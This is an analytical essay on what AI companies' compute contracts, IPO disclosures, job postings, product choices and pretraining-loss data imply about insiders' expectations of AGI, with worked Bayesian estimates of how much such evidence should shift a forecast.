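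The long contracts are more informative about managers' forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's total commitments at roughly $800 billion in October. Anthropic reported $895.4 billion on November 2, and an amendment eight days later raised the figure to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Almost all of the money is for compute and infrastructure.

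How much of this spending Anthropic could avoid depends on the contract. A draft of the prospectus that Reuters saw in September covered $518 billion in agreements with six suppliers. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* gives the terms of the five largest.

| Supplier | Amount in the September draft | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leased equipment) | $161.2 billion | Largely non-cancelable |
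| Google | $111.1 billion | Anthropic pays any shortfall if it uses less |
| Amazon | $110 billion | Similar to Google's |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Up to $84.5 billion | Largely cancelable with 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | Non-cancelable unless Microsoft breaks the agreement |

About 80% of the $518 billion was therefore firm, but that share may not apply to the later total of $900.9 billion. By November, Anthropic's firm commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft had risen to $276.2 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), although Anthropic pays only as they deliver the capacity. Adding the Broadcom leases brings the firm part to at least $437 billion, nearly half of the $900.9 billion.

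Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX shows that a headline figure can mislead. SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), put the price at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and allowed either side to leave on 90 days' notice. Three years of payments come to about $45 billion, but Anthropic is only ever committed to the next three months, or $3.75 billion. Managers could sign such a deal with very little confidence in demand for 2029.

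### The growth Anthropic needs

Only $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. That is close to Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion and a small fraction of the $1 trillion-a-year order that Amodei had said could bankrupt the company.

Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of the total by the end of 2030, including an average of about $117 billion a year from October 2027 onward. If compute continued to take 74% of revenue, the company would need about $158 billion a year in revenue to pay for this, 2.3 times its current rate. The remaining $449 billion averages about $30 billion a year over the 15 years to 2045.

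Anthropic's customers have promised much less. About 80% of its revenue in the first half came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can leave with little or no notice. In June Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract. Its managers must therefore be fairly confident that customers will stay and buy more, because Anthropic bears most of the loss if they don't.

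They don't have to expect AGI, though. Revenue rose about 12-fold in the year to the third quarter, so someone who thought progress in AI was about to slow sharply could still expect revenue to grow another 2.3-fold by 2029. Anthropic's commitments are compatible with Amodei's forecast that industry revenue will reach trillions of dollars before 2030, since the company can still order more, but they would also make sense for someone who expected revenue to reach that level in the mid-2030s.

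Amodei has explained why the commitments are so far below his forecast. At a conference in December 2025, he said that Anthropic planned for a low-growth case near the 10th percentile, which it thought it had a 90% chance of beating. If the company still follows this rule, its contracts reflect the pessimistic end of its managers' forecast. Managers whose 10th percentile for 2029 was $158 billion would sign the same contracts whether their median was $300 billion or $3 trillion.

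### Statements made under legal liability

A prospectus also contains statements about the future, which deserve more weight than those made in an interview. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company over an important false statement in the prospectus, or an omission that makes it misleading, without having to prove that anyone intended to deceive them. A 1995 law protects many corporate forecasts from lawsuits, but not those made in an initial public offering.

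This liability makes the revenue and commitment figures more trustworthy. It also discourages bold predictions, so Anthropic's managers might expect trillions in revenue but leave that out of the prospectus. Mowshowitz thought the company was trying to sound as normal as possible. The lack of an AGI forecast is therefore poor evidence that managers do not have one.

A general warning in a prospectus that AI might become dangerous or disrupt the business would reveal little about what managers expect. Investors rarely sue a company for warning them too much, and lawyers include many risks as a precaution. Anthropic's prospectus has 93 pages of risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

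In the November 2 amendment, Anthropic added an unusually specific warning that its internal estimates and expectations for future models indicate it may "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Under that definition, AI would be speeding up AI research enough to bring extra safety rules into force. The word "may" protects Anthropic if the acceleration does not come, but the statement would have been false when it was filed if the company had no such internal estimates.

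The warning is good evidence that people inside Anthropic expect AI to speed up the company's research greatly, and soon. It also had an advantage for Anthropic, since some investors would see faster research as a reason to buy. But Anthropic had to admit that it might soon face stricter rules, when it could have stayed vague. The estimates might still be wrong, and much faster research would not necessarily produce AGI, because compute or experiment time might become the new limit.

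Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing supports the same conclusion. He concluded that Anthropic's core business plan was "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals if it failed. A few sentences in the prospectus are better evidence on this question than $900 billion of contracts, because Anthropic would need much of the same compute to sell an ordinary coding assistant to a rapidly growing number of customers.

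### Chip buyers, landlords and labs

One data centre can involve several companies, and each needs to believe something different. Meta mostly uses its chips in its own products. At a 15% required return and 25% depreciation, $100 of chips has to earn $40 in its first year, through better advertising or new services. In October Meta told investors that its AI system Muse was very expensive to run, but that it expected to make the system more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. A manager who believed this could justify a large order of chips without believing that Muse would ever do most intellectual work.

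A cloud company that rents out its machines, like a landlord, mainly needs a tenant who will pay. Suppose it spends $100 billion on a data centre for a lab, and the contract is worth $130 billion today if the lab pays in full. If the lab fails, the company can rent the machines to others for $70 billion. The deal breaks even if the lab has a 50% chance of paying. If all the labs failed together, the machines might bring in only $20 billion, and the lab would need a 73% chance of paying for the deal to break even.

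Tenants can pay rent with money from investors as well as customers. Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports that the November share sale raised another $81.3 billion. The company itself, rather than existing shareholders, offered almost all the shares, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The two sums together are about three times what Anthropic owes its suppliers over the next year, so a landlord could feel safe until 2029 even if it doubted Anthropic's forecasts.

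Google, Amazon and Microsoft are also investors in Anthropic, and some of the money they invest comes back to them as payment for computing. Their capital spending therefore depends partly on their willingness to finance their own customer. Oracle instead reduces its risk by having customers in many of its large AI contracts pay for the chips in advance or supply their own, so it can sign these contracts with much less confidence in AI than its customers need.

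The lab has to make the most demanding forecast, because it owes rent on its compute whether or not its customers stay. It also has to expect some benefit from its research. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent four times as much on compute for research and development as on compute for serving customers. Existing demand for Claude, its AI model, cannot directly explain the research and development spending, but competition can explain much of it, since a lab that stopped improving its models might lose its customers to a rival within months.

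### How much ordinary demand can explain

Customers have already signed contracts for much of what the hyperscalers are building. In the spring of 2026, Google's cloud business had a backlog of $460 billion in signed orders, Microsoft had $627 billion and Oracle had $553 billion. The total was $1.64 trillion, more than the roughly $1 trillion the three companies were expected to spend on capital projects in 2026 and 2027.

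These contracts explain less of the construction than their totals suggest. They include ordinary software and storage, and the revenue must also pay for electricity and staff. A large part of the revenue comes from AI labs, whose ability to pay depends on their own customers and investors. Hyperscalers can build on the strength of these contracts without expecting AGI, so explaining their spending also requires knowing what the labs and their investors expect.

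The five companies would own $2.16 trillion of capital at the end of 2027. At 40 cents a year per dollar, that capital must bring in about $865 billion a year from final customers, over $600 billion more than in 2022. Anthropic's entire revenue is running at $68 billion a year, and Microsoft's AI business was running at $37 billion in the spring. Some of the return will come from better search results and advertisements, which companies do not report as AI revenue. But present demand falls well short, so managers must expect several more years of rapid growth.

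Amazon's stated forecast is of this kind. It believes its cloud business can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and reach $1 trillion in yearly revenue within five to ten years. Fitzgerald counted no mentions of superintelligence in Amazon's or Alphabet's October results. Executives might avoid the word with shareholders worried about spending, but they also don't need to expect superintelligence to justify their budgets. If businesses keep finding uses for AI in programming, accounting and customer service, the growth could come from models only moderately better than today's.

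Ordinary demand would be a much less convincing explanation if spending kept rising at its recent pace. In Wachter and Wachter's singularity scenario, companies invest about $3.2 trillion a year after 2030, roughly four times the spending for 2026 and similar to what Amodei's figures imply for the whole industry by 2029. Managers who expected to break even on that much equipment would have to believe AI would earn several trillion dollars a year, which would be hard without it doing a large share of the work people are now paid to do.

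## What AI companies' hiring and product choices imply

If managers at AI companies expect AI to take over much of people's work within a few years, the companies' hiring and products might show it. So far the companies look fairly ordinary. They recruit large sales teams, and some are designing gadgets. Some writers conclude that the managers do not really expect AGI soon.

### What the job advertisements show

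*What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) examines the jobs that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind were advertising in early March. Sales and related roles had become the largest category of openings at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Share of open posts | Anthropic, a year earlier | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, a year earlier | OpenAI, March 2026 |
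|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and related work | 17% | 31% | 18% | 28% |
| Part of this that helps customers adopt AI | 5% | 11% | 11% | 17% |

Research made up only 12% of the openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

Much of the growth was in technical jobs helping customers find uses for AI and build it into their businesses. Denain and Hutcheson infer that customers are struggling to make full use of the products. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argued that a real AGI would be easier to bring into a company than a new employee, because it could read all the company's messages and documents in minutes. If so, the need for these engineers shows that the models on sale in 2026 were not AGI. But it is weak evidence of what managers expect from models in 2029, because the engineers are hired to help sell the present ones.

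A lab can seek more researchers even as research makes up a smaller share of its job openings. If a lab advertised 20 research posts out of 100 one year and 48 out of 400 the next, its research openings would more than double while their share fell from 20% to 12%.

Job openings also don't reliably show how many people a team has or will hire. Denain and Hutcheson warn that a team with 20 openings may be large and growing or may not exist yet, and that one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends* (2026), which tracks OpenAI's job board, counted 749 openings in August. One of them, for a researcher in robustness and safety training, had been open for more than three years. OpenAI may have hired several people through that advertisement or never found anyone suitable. Labs also recruit leading researchers through private offers and by buying start-ups, so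 job boards probably understate their interest in research.

Anthropic's share prospectus gives a better count of its employees. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), the company grew from about 940 people at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 at the end of September 2026. Its headcount therefore grew 2.7-fold per year, slightly faster than the 2.4-fold Heninger and Kidd had estimated.

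Revenue grew even faster. Anthropic's yearly revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in twelve months. At the old ratio, it would have needed about 25,000 people to earn the same revenue. AI may have made its staff more productive, but the ratio would probably have risen anyway, because when a customer uses Claude twice as much, Anthropic needs more chips but hardly any more people.

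### Engineers at companies where AI writes the code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from the low single digits before it released its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI has reported that its AI agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday, according to Constantin (2026) in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*.

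The usual argument is that a company can automate much of its coding and still need thousands of new employees, because engineers do much more than write code. A sceptic could reply that the hiring means either the automation figures are hype or the managers expect the automation to stall.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, divide software engineering into deciding what to build, executing the plan, and delivering something that people have tested and take responsibility for. They cite a review in which developers spent 9% to 61% of their time coding, depending on the study. AI has greatly sped up execution, but they expect the rest of the job to keep engineers employed however capable AI becomes. Once a company can leave a decision to AI, its competitors can too, so people move on to harder decisions that still give the company an advantage.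 Law and custom can also require a person to remain responsible for the result.

On this account, a lab would keep hiring engineers even if its managers expected extremely capable models. Continued hiring might then suggest that managers doubt the technology will replace people, but it would not suggest that they doubt the technology itself.

Anthropic partly agrees, reporting that human review became a bottleneck as Claude produced more code. But it also offers some evidence that AI is improving at the other parts of the job. It estimates that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. It also tested its models' research judgement on 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. Its best model in April 2026 proposed a better next step than the researcher 64% of the time, up from 51% for its best model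 the previous November.

That test overstates the models' judgement, because Anthropic chose moments when people had made mistakes. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Researchers' judgement was therefore still worth paying for in the spring of 2026. The improvement is evidence against the idea that deciding what to do is beyond AI, but it does not affect Narayanan and Kapoor's point about responsibility.

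### How much more an engineer produces

Anthropic says that eightfold growth in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When it polled 130 research staff in March, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. The company thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, tried to work out what the extra code was worth. He assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding before AI, and that AI did not help with the other half. In the simplest economic model, if the amount of code rises by a factor M and coding took a share β of the time, total output rises by

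M<sup>β</sup> = 8<sup>0.5</sup> ≈ 2.8.

The model assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, for example when a researcher runs more experiments instead of thinking longer about which to run. If researchers needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could only double their output of each, so they could not have produced eight times as much code unless much of it was useless.

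Some of this code is probably of little use. Kwa lists things his colleagues now build but would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another. AI may also use more lines of code to do the same job. A rough correction for this, based on an earlier METR experiment, brings his estimate down to about 2. His central estimate is 2.5, and he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Since research also needs compute, he calculates that even a 2.8-fold gain for researchers might speed up Anthropic's overall progress only 1.8-fold.

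Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study that suggests a much smaller gain. It covered 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. AI agents increased the amount of code eightfold there too, but the developers released only 30% more software. For Kwa's formula to give a 30% gain, β would have to be about 0.13, as if coding had been an eighth of the job. Counting releases may understate the gain, because developers may put more into each one. Developers on GitHub may also differ from researchers at a frontier lab, who can turn extra code into extra experiments.

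### What a hire is worth if the job will soon disappear

Managers who expect AI to take over a job may still want to fill it. Let v be the value of an engineer's work in a year without AI. A manager who expects her to stay five years, with no help from AI, counts on 5v in total. A manager who expects AI to make her four times as productive for 18 months and then replace her counts on 1.5 × 4v, or 6v, so he has more reason to hire her.

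The result depends on how much AI helps and for how long. The last column of the table assumes her pay is v/2 a year.

| What the manager expects | Value of her work | Value after pay |
|---|---|---|
| No help from AI for five years | 5v | 2.5v |
| Four times the output for 18 months, then replacement | 6v | 5.25v |
| 2.5 times the output for 18 months, then replacement | 3.75v | 3v |
| Four times the output for five years | 20v | 17.5v |

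With Kwa's 2.5-fold gain, her work is worth less in total than it would be over five years without AI. Its value minus her pay is still slightly higher, because the company stops paying her when AI takes over her job.

The last row is the more realistic forecast for a doubter at a frontier lab, who can see what the present tools do as well as anyone. If he expects the fourfold gain to last but does not expect AI to replace the new hire, he values her at 20v, more than three times as much as a colleague who expects replacement in 18 months. So when managers agree about the present tools, expecting early replacement does make a manager value a hire less.

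The prospect of AI replacing an engineer seldom makes hiring her a bad idea, though. Suppose finding and training her costs v, and she then brings in 3.5v a year after pay. The company recovers the cost in about three and a half months, so managers would leave the post empty only if they expected AI to replace her before then. Hiring an engineer commits a lab to far less than building a data centre does, so it requires a much less confident forecast of the next five years.

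These figures hold only if each additional engineer is as useful as the last. Even apart from diminishing returns and the difficulty of coordinating a larger team, a lab might run out of work. If a team has a fixed amount of work and AI makes everyone four times as productive, the team needs 10 people instead of 40.

Anthropic does not seem close to that point. It says AI has produced far more ideas and projects than its staff can pursue. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 corrections that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years, so without AI the company would probably never have done the work. While such work remains, a tool that makes engineers more productive can lead a lab to want more of them.

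### Advertising, apps and devices

Newport thought that a company expecting to transform the economy would not bother with Sora, and the same argument could apply to devices. In March 2026 OpenAI had 15 openings for a consumer device, which Denain and Hutcheson infer is portable, with a camera and its own AI chip. It also had two openings for new social products and one for a service that would train workers, certify their skills and match them with employers. That last project seems odd if OpenAI's managers expect AI to do most intellectual work soon.

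None of these projects accounted for much of OpenAI's hiring. The device made up roughly 2% of the about 700 jobs the company was advertising. An engineer who designs cameras could not easily switch to training language models, so the device takes little from AGI research except money. Sora supports Newport's argument better, because making videos used chips that researchers could have used.

Altman's reply, that OpenAI needs capital, makes sense if the money arrives in time. An app that uses $1 billion of compute this year and earns $1.5 billion next year leaves a lab with an extra $500 million for research. That money would be useful to managers who expected AGI in five years, but would come too late for those who expected it in six months. Launching such an app is therefore some evidence that managers don't expect AGI within months, but hardly any evidence that they don't expect it in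 five years. Altman's reply also depends on the app making a profit, and Sora's closure within months suggests that it was not a dependable source of money.

A device may take years to design, manufacture and sell in large numbers, so it is a poor way to pay for research if AGI is close. But managers might still want one because, without it, OpenAI has to reach most consumers through phones and computers whose software other companies control. Zuckerberg worried about the same dependence at Facebook. AGI would make this dependence more damaging, so a manager who expected AGI in three years might want the device even more than one who did not expect it at all.

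The pressure for revenue has grown. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026), the company reportedly wants employees to concentrate on raising revenue in the short term instead of adding users. One would expect this of a lab with large compute bills, but also of any company about to sell shares, whatever its managers think about AGI.

Anthropic was not advertising jobs for a comparable device, and most of its product openings were for improving what it already sold. This does not necessarily mean that its managers expect AGI sooner than OpenAI's do, because Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and can pay for research without first winning over consumers.

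### Teaching models one skill at a time

The need for product revenue answers Patel's argument less directly, because his argument is about research spending. He thinks paying to teach models one skill at a time makes sense only if they will not soon be able to learn on the job, as people do without first practicing every program they might use. Much of the money goes to practice environments, where a model attempts a task and is rewarded when it succeeds. Labs also pay doctors and other experts to write questions and example answers.

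The job advertisements confirm that labs take the training seriously. Anthropic was hiring for a team that builds practice environments and manages the suppliers, and for another that builds very realistic settings for long tasks. xAI had 27 openings for people to produce or label data.

One objection Patel considers is that labs need this training only to build an automated AI researcher, and millions of copies of that researcher could then work out how to make models learn from experience. He finds it very implausible that an AI without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people have failed to solve for decades. He also notes that labs teach models a consultant's skill with PowerPoint, which an AI researcher would not need.

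The other objection is that teaching a skill once, during training, is cheaper than having every copy of the model learn it separately for each customer. Patel accepts this for common tools such as web browsers. But he thinks most jobs depend on knowledge of a particular company, which no lab could teach in advance.

Patel's case against the automated researcher looks weaker than it did in December 2025, because Anthropic's prospectus, as Mowshowitz found, includes a plan to use AI to build better AI. The plan may fail for the reason Patel gives, but his argument was about what labs' actions reveal about their beliefs. Managers who believe in this plan have good reason to train models on coding and experiments, even if those models still learn poorly on the job.

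The PowerPoint training needs a different explanation, which could be revenue. Suppose teaching a model to build financial models costs $10 million and brings in $20 million a year. The lab recovers its money in six months, so it should pay for the training even if its managers are certain that models will learn such skills unaided in a year. Patel's choice between soon and not soon also leaves out managers who are unsure. If they think there is only a 50% chance that models will learn the skills unaided by then, they have even more reason to pay.

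The training may also improve models more broadly. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for its main models over 18 months, so their gains in that time came from later stages of training. A lab might therefore buy many narrow tasks in the hope that training on all of them will produce a more general ability.

Patel's argument is most convincing against someone who thinks models will learn on the job within a few months, because even profitable training would then have little time to pay for itself. It is much less convincing against a forecast of AGI in five years. Patel expects AGI, which he defines as the complete automation of 95% of knowledge work, within the next decade or two.

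### Staffing changes that would separate the explanations

Job cuts may not reveal much more than continued hiring does. At ordinary companies, cuts that managers attribute to AI are often misleading. When the payments company Block announced 4,000 layoffs in February 2026, its founder, Jack Dorsey, gave AI as the reason. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Block had more than tripled its workforce during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. They also cite a survey in which 59% of American hiring managers admitted that they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounds better than a lack of money.

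Some managers do seem to act on forecasts. In another cited survey, of more than 1,000 executives, 21% said they had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, while only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had already introduced. Those executives were buying AI rather than building it, so their cuts may show only that they believed what they had read about AI.

The most informative change at a frontier lab would be a fall in research hiring while research compute kept growing. The growth in compute would make a shortage of money an unlikely explanation, and flat or falling pay offers would make a shortage of recruits unlikely. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that people will still be deciding what to do and checking the results, so a large and lasting fall in research hiring would count against their account. A company-wide total like Anthropic's 5,300 could hide such a fall.

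Outsiders would also need to rule out that a lab hired fewer researchers because cheaper chips let it run many more experiments. Its managers could make that choice without expecting AGI. Reduced hiring would be a stronger sign that they expected AGI if the lab also published evidence that AI was choosing the experiments and people were mainly checking them.

Even a clear fall in research hiring might come too late to help a forecaster. A new researcher can pay for herself within months, so a lab has little reason to stop recruiting until AI can almost do her job. The fall would then be better evidence of what the lab's unreleased models could already do than of what its managers expected over the next five years.

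A lab's long-term commitments to staff would be better evidence of those expectations. Managers who thought they would need few researchers after 2028 might replace four-year share awards with two-year ones, stop training graduates who take a long time to become useful, and avoid ten-year office leases. Each of these changes could have another cause, such as a plan to move to another city. But if a lab with plenty of money made all three while still paying heavily for experienced researchers, its managers would probably expect to need people for only a few more years.

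## How much to change an AI forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving within five years, and then learns that AI companies are spending heavily. How much she should change her forecast depends on how well the spending reflects insiders' beliefs and how well those beliefs predict what will happen.

### A calculation with two links

All the probabilities here are illustrative. Suppose insiders expect AGI within five years with probability 0.8 if it is coming and 0.5 if it is not. Managers who expect it spend heavily with probability 0.9. Managers who don't expect it still do so with probability 0.6, because they have rivals to match and customers to serve. The probability of heavy spending is then

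0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84 if AGI is coming, and

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75 if it is not.

The likelihood ratio is 0.84/0.75, or 1.12. Multiplying odds of 30 to 70 by 1.12 gives a probability of about 32%, so the forecaster should raise the forecast by two percentage points. The table gives the results under other assumptions.

| Change to the assumptions | Likelihood ratio | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|
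| None | 1.12 | 32% |
| Managers who don't expect AGI seldom spend heavily (0.1 instead of 0.6) | 1.48 | 39% |
| Insiders forecast very well (0.9 and 0.1 instead of 0.8 and 0.5) | 1.38 | 37% |
| Both of these changes | 4.56 | 66% |
| Insiders expect AGI equally often whether or not it is coming | 1 | 30% |

Strengthening one link has a limited effect. Even if spending revealed insiders' beliefs perfectly, the ratio would be at most 1.6 (0.8/0.5), which would raise the forecast from 30% to 41%. Justifying a rise to 66% would require arguing both that insiders are excellent forecasters and that companies hardly ever spend heavily without expecting AGI. The second claim is hard to defend because ordinary demand, rivalry and the fear of underinvesting can also produce large budgets.

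Choosing whose spending to watch does not help much either. People who doubt AGI rarely start a company to build it, so a lab's managers might expect AGI with probability 0.95 if it is coming and 0.8 if it is not. A hyperscaler's finance department is presumably harder to persuade. If it would expect AGI with probability 0.5 if AGI is coming and 0.2 if it is not, its belief is much better evidence than the lab's. But a hyperscaler can rent its machines to paying tenants, so it might spend heavily with probability 0.95 if it expects AGI and 0.8 if it does not. With the original figures for the lab's spending, heavy spending by either company raises the forecast from 30% to only 31%.

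### Counting the same evidence twice

Five hyperscalers are spending heavily, but a forecaster can apply the ratio of 1.12 five times only if their budgets are independent. That would give 43%, but herding and rivalry make independence unlikely. If all five companies share one forecast, their budgets only show more clearly what that forecast is, and the answer is 38%. If four of the companies are copying the first, the answer is 32%.

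The same problem arises when a forecaster uses both what a manager says and what he buys. Amodei's public forecast and Anthropic's orders for compute both reflect his beliefs. A forecaster who has already changed her own forecast because of his interview can learn from the orders whether he meant what he said, but she should not count them as a second expert's opinion.

Many AI forecasts also already account for spending. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* discusses the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. It projects that training compute will keep growing at its recent rate through 2026 because companies will have finished gigawatt data centres by then. A forecaster who starts from a projection like this and then moves her forecast earlier because the construction is impressive counts the construction twice.

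Spending can therefore affect a forecast in two ways, as a cause of progress and as a sign of what managers believe. If a government forced cloud companies to build data centres, AI would progress faster, but forecasters would learn nothing about what managers expect. Signing an enormous binding contract would show that a lab's managers were confident, even if the lab then could not get electricity and the contract did nothing to speed up AI.

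Spending also speeds up progress directly, and this may well change the forecast more than the evidence about insiders' beliefs does. Suppose the forecaster thinks AGI requires a certain number of further doublings of research compute, and has assumed one doubling a year. She then learns of orders that will double it twice next year. She should now expect AGI a year earlier, whatever the buyers believe. If she had given each of the next six years a 6% chance, her five-year forecast rises from 30% to 36%. The evidence about insiders' beliefs added only two points. But if she had expected the orders, her forecast already includes the speedup, and she should not add it again.

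### How good insiders' forecasts have been

The second link depends on how well insiders predict AI. The best recent evidence is Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. By Todd's account, it would have been reasonable to assume that whatever they promised within six months would take six to 18 months.

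Some of the misses were large. In August 2025 or soon after, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September of that year. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician used AI to prove one of these, the Riemann hypothesis. In the scenario *AI 2027*, which many readers thought wildly aggressive, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year by that month. Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion a year at that point.

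Outsiders' forecasts have sometimes been close. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's one-year forecasts for several tests with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Respondents were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, and about 13 points too low on a test of simple computer tasks. Insiders' advantage over informed outsiders therefore seems modest over a year, and may come partly from being optimistic when optimism was right.

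Company leaders look worse on a list of their boldest claims. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by August, and only one, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, had come true. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code. A list of bold predictions will include many failures, and some of these were closer to right than "missed" implies. Amodei made his prediction in March 2025, with a deadline of three to six months. Fourteen months later, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code at his own company, though not at most others, which is roughly the delay Todd's rule allows for.

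Another of Anthropic's forecasts is now coming due. In March 2025 it told the US government that "powerful AI" could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes its description, which included using any interface available to a person doing digital work and reasoning through tasks that take days or weeks. The word "could" makes the forecast almost impossible to refute. By February 2026 Amodei was giving roughly even odds that something similar would take one to three years, so his expected date had slipped by perhaps a year. Extending his new forecast as far as Todd's rule allows would turn one to three years into one to nine, though Todd derived the rule from much shorter forecasts.

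These results mostly concern a period of rapid progress. They suggest that insiders tend to expect a breakthrough when one is coming, which is the 0.8 in the calculation. To estimate the 0.5, forecasters need older cases, in which no breakthrough was coming. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took almost 40 years for a computer to beat the reigning champion. In 1965 Simon, who knew as much about the technology as anyone and had no company to promote, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

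Simon's field was tiny and his computers were weak, so his errors may provide little evidence about managers who can watch their systems improve every month. But they show that expert insiders can expect AGI soon when it is decades away. If today's lab leaders would have been just as confident in a world where AI was about to stall, their good record since 2025 does not change the likelihood ratio.

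### Measurements of the technology

Forecasters can sometimes avoid both links by measuring the technology itself. In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict text before the later stages of training. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, acknowledged that this would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. OpenAI also stood to gain, since it wanted other labs to accept limits based on this measure. Still, a series of measurements on a fixed set of data is harder to exaggerate than a forecast.

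Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. With natural logarithms, a drop from 0.99 to 0.76 means the typical probability given to the correct next piece rose from 37% to 47%.

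*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Loss would fall from 0.76 to the middle of that range in about five months at the new rate, but would take more than three years at the old one.

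The acceleration may be partly a one-time recovery. The forum user gw pointed out in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale pretraining for two years. It may then have fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing power it already had. If so, the average over the whole record, roughly 0.05 a year, is a better guide to the future. At that rate, the same improvement would take about 17 months.

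Such an explanation can change a forecast a lot. Suppose the data had a 20% chance of showing a genuine, lasting acceleration if AGI is coming within five years and a 5% chance if it is not. That ratio of 4 would raise a 30% forecast to 63%. Now add a 30% chance, in either case, that OpenAI's recovery produced the same pattern. The probabilities become 50% and 35%, the ratio falls to about 1.4, and the forecast rises only to 38%. These numbers are invented too, but even the lower ratio changes the forecast more than heavy spending did.

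There are also doubts about what loss measures. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more useful. The researcher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the graph could be an artifact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test data are limited. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capabilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

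Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the same point about reinforcement learning in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), when he published Anthropic's own loss curve in December. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* tried to measure how much loss leaves out. It found that among models anyone can download, those with the same loss still improved about half as fast as the best ones did overall. Loss can therefore stay flat while AI improves, and it can fall quickly without a matching jump in ability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indices of capability did not speed up when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use the chance to write a longer answer.

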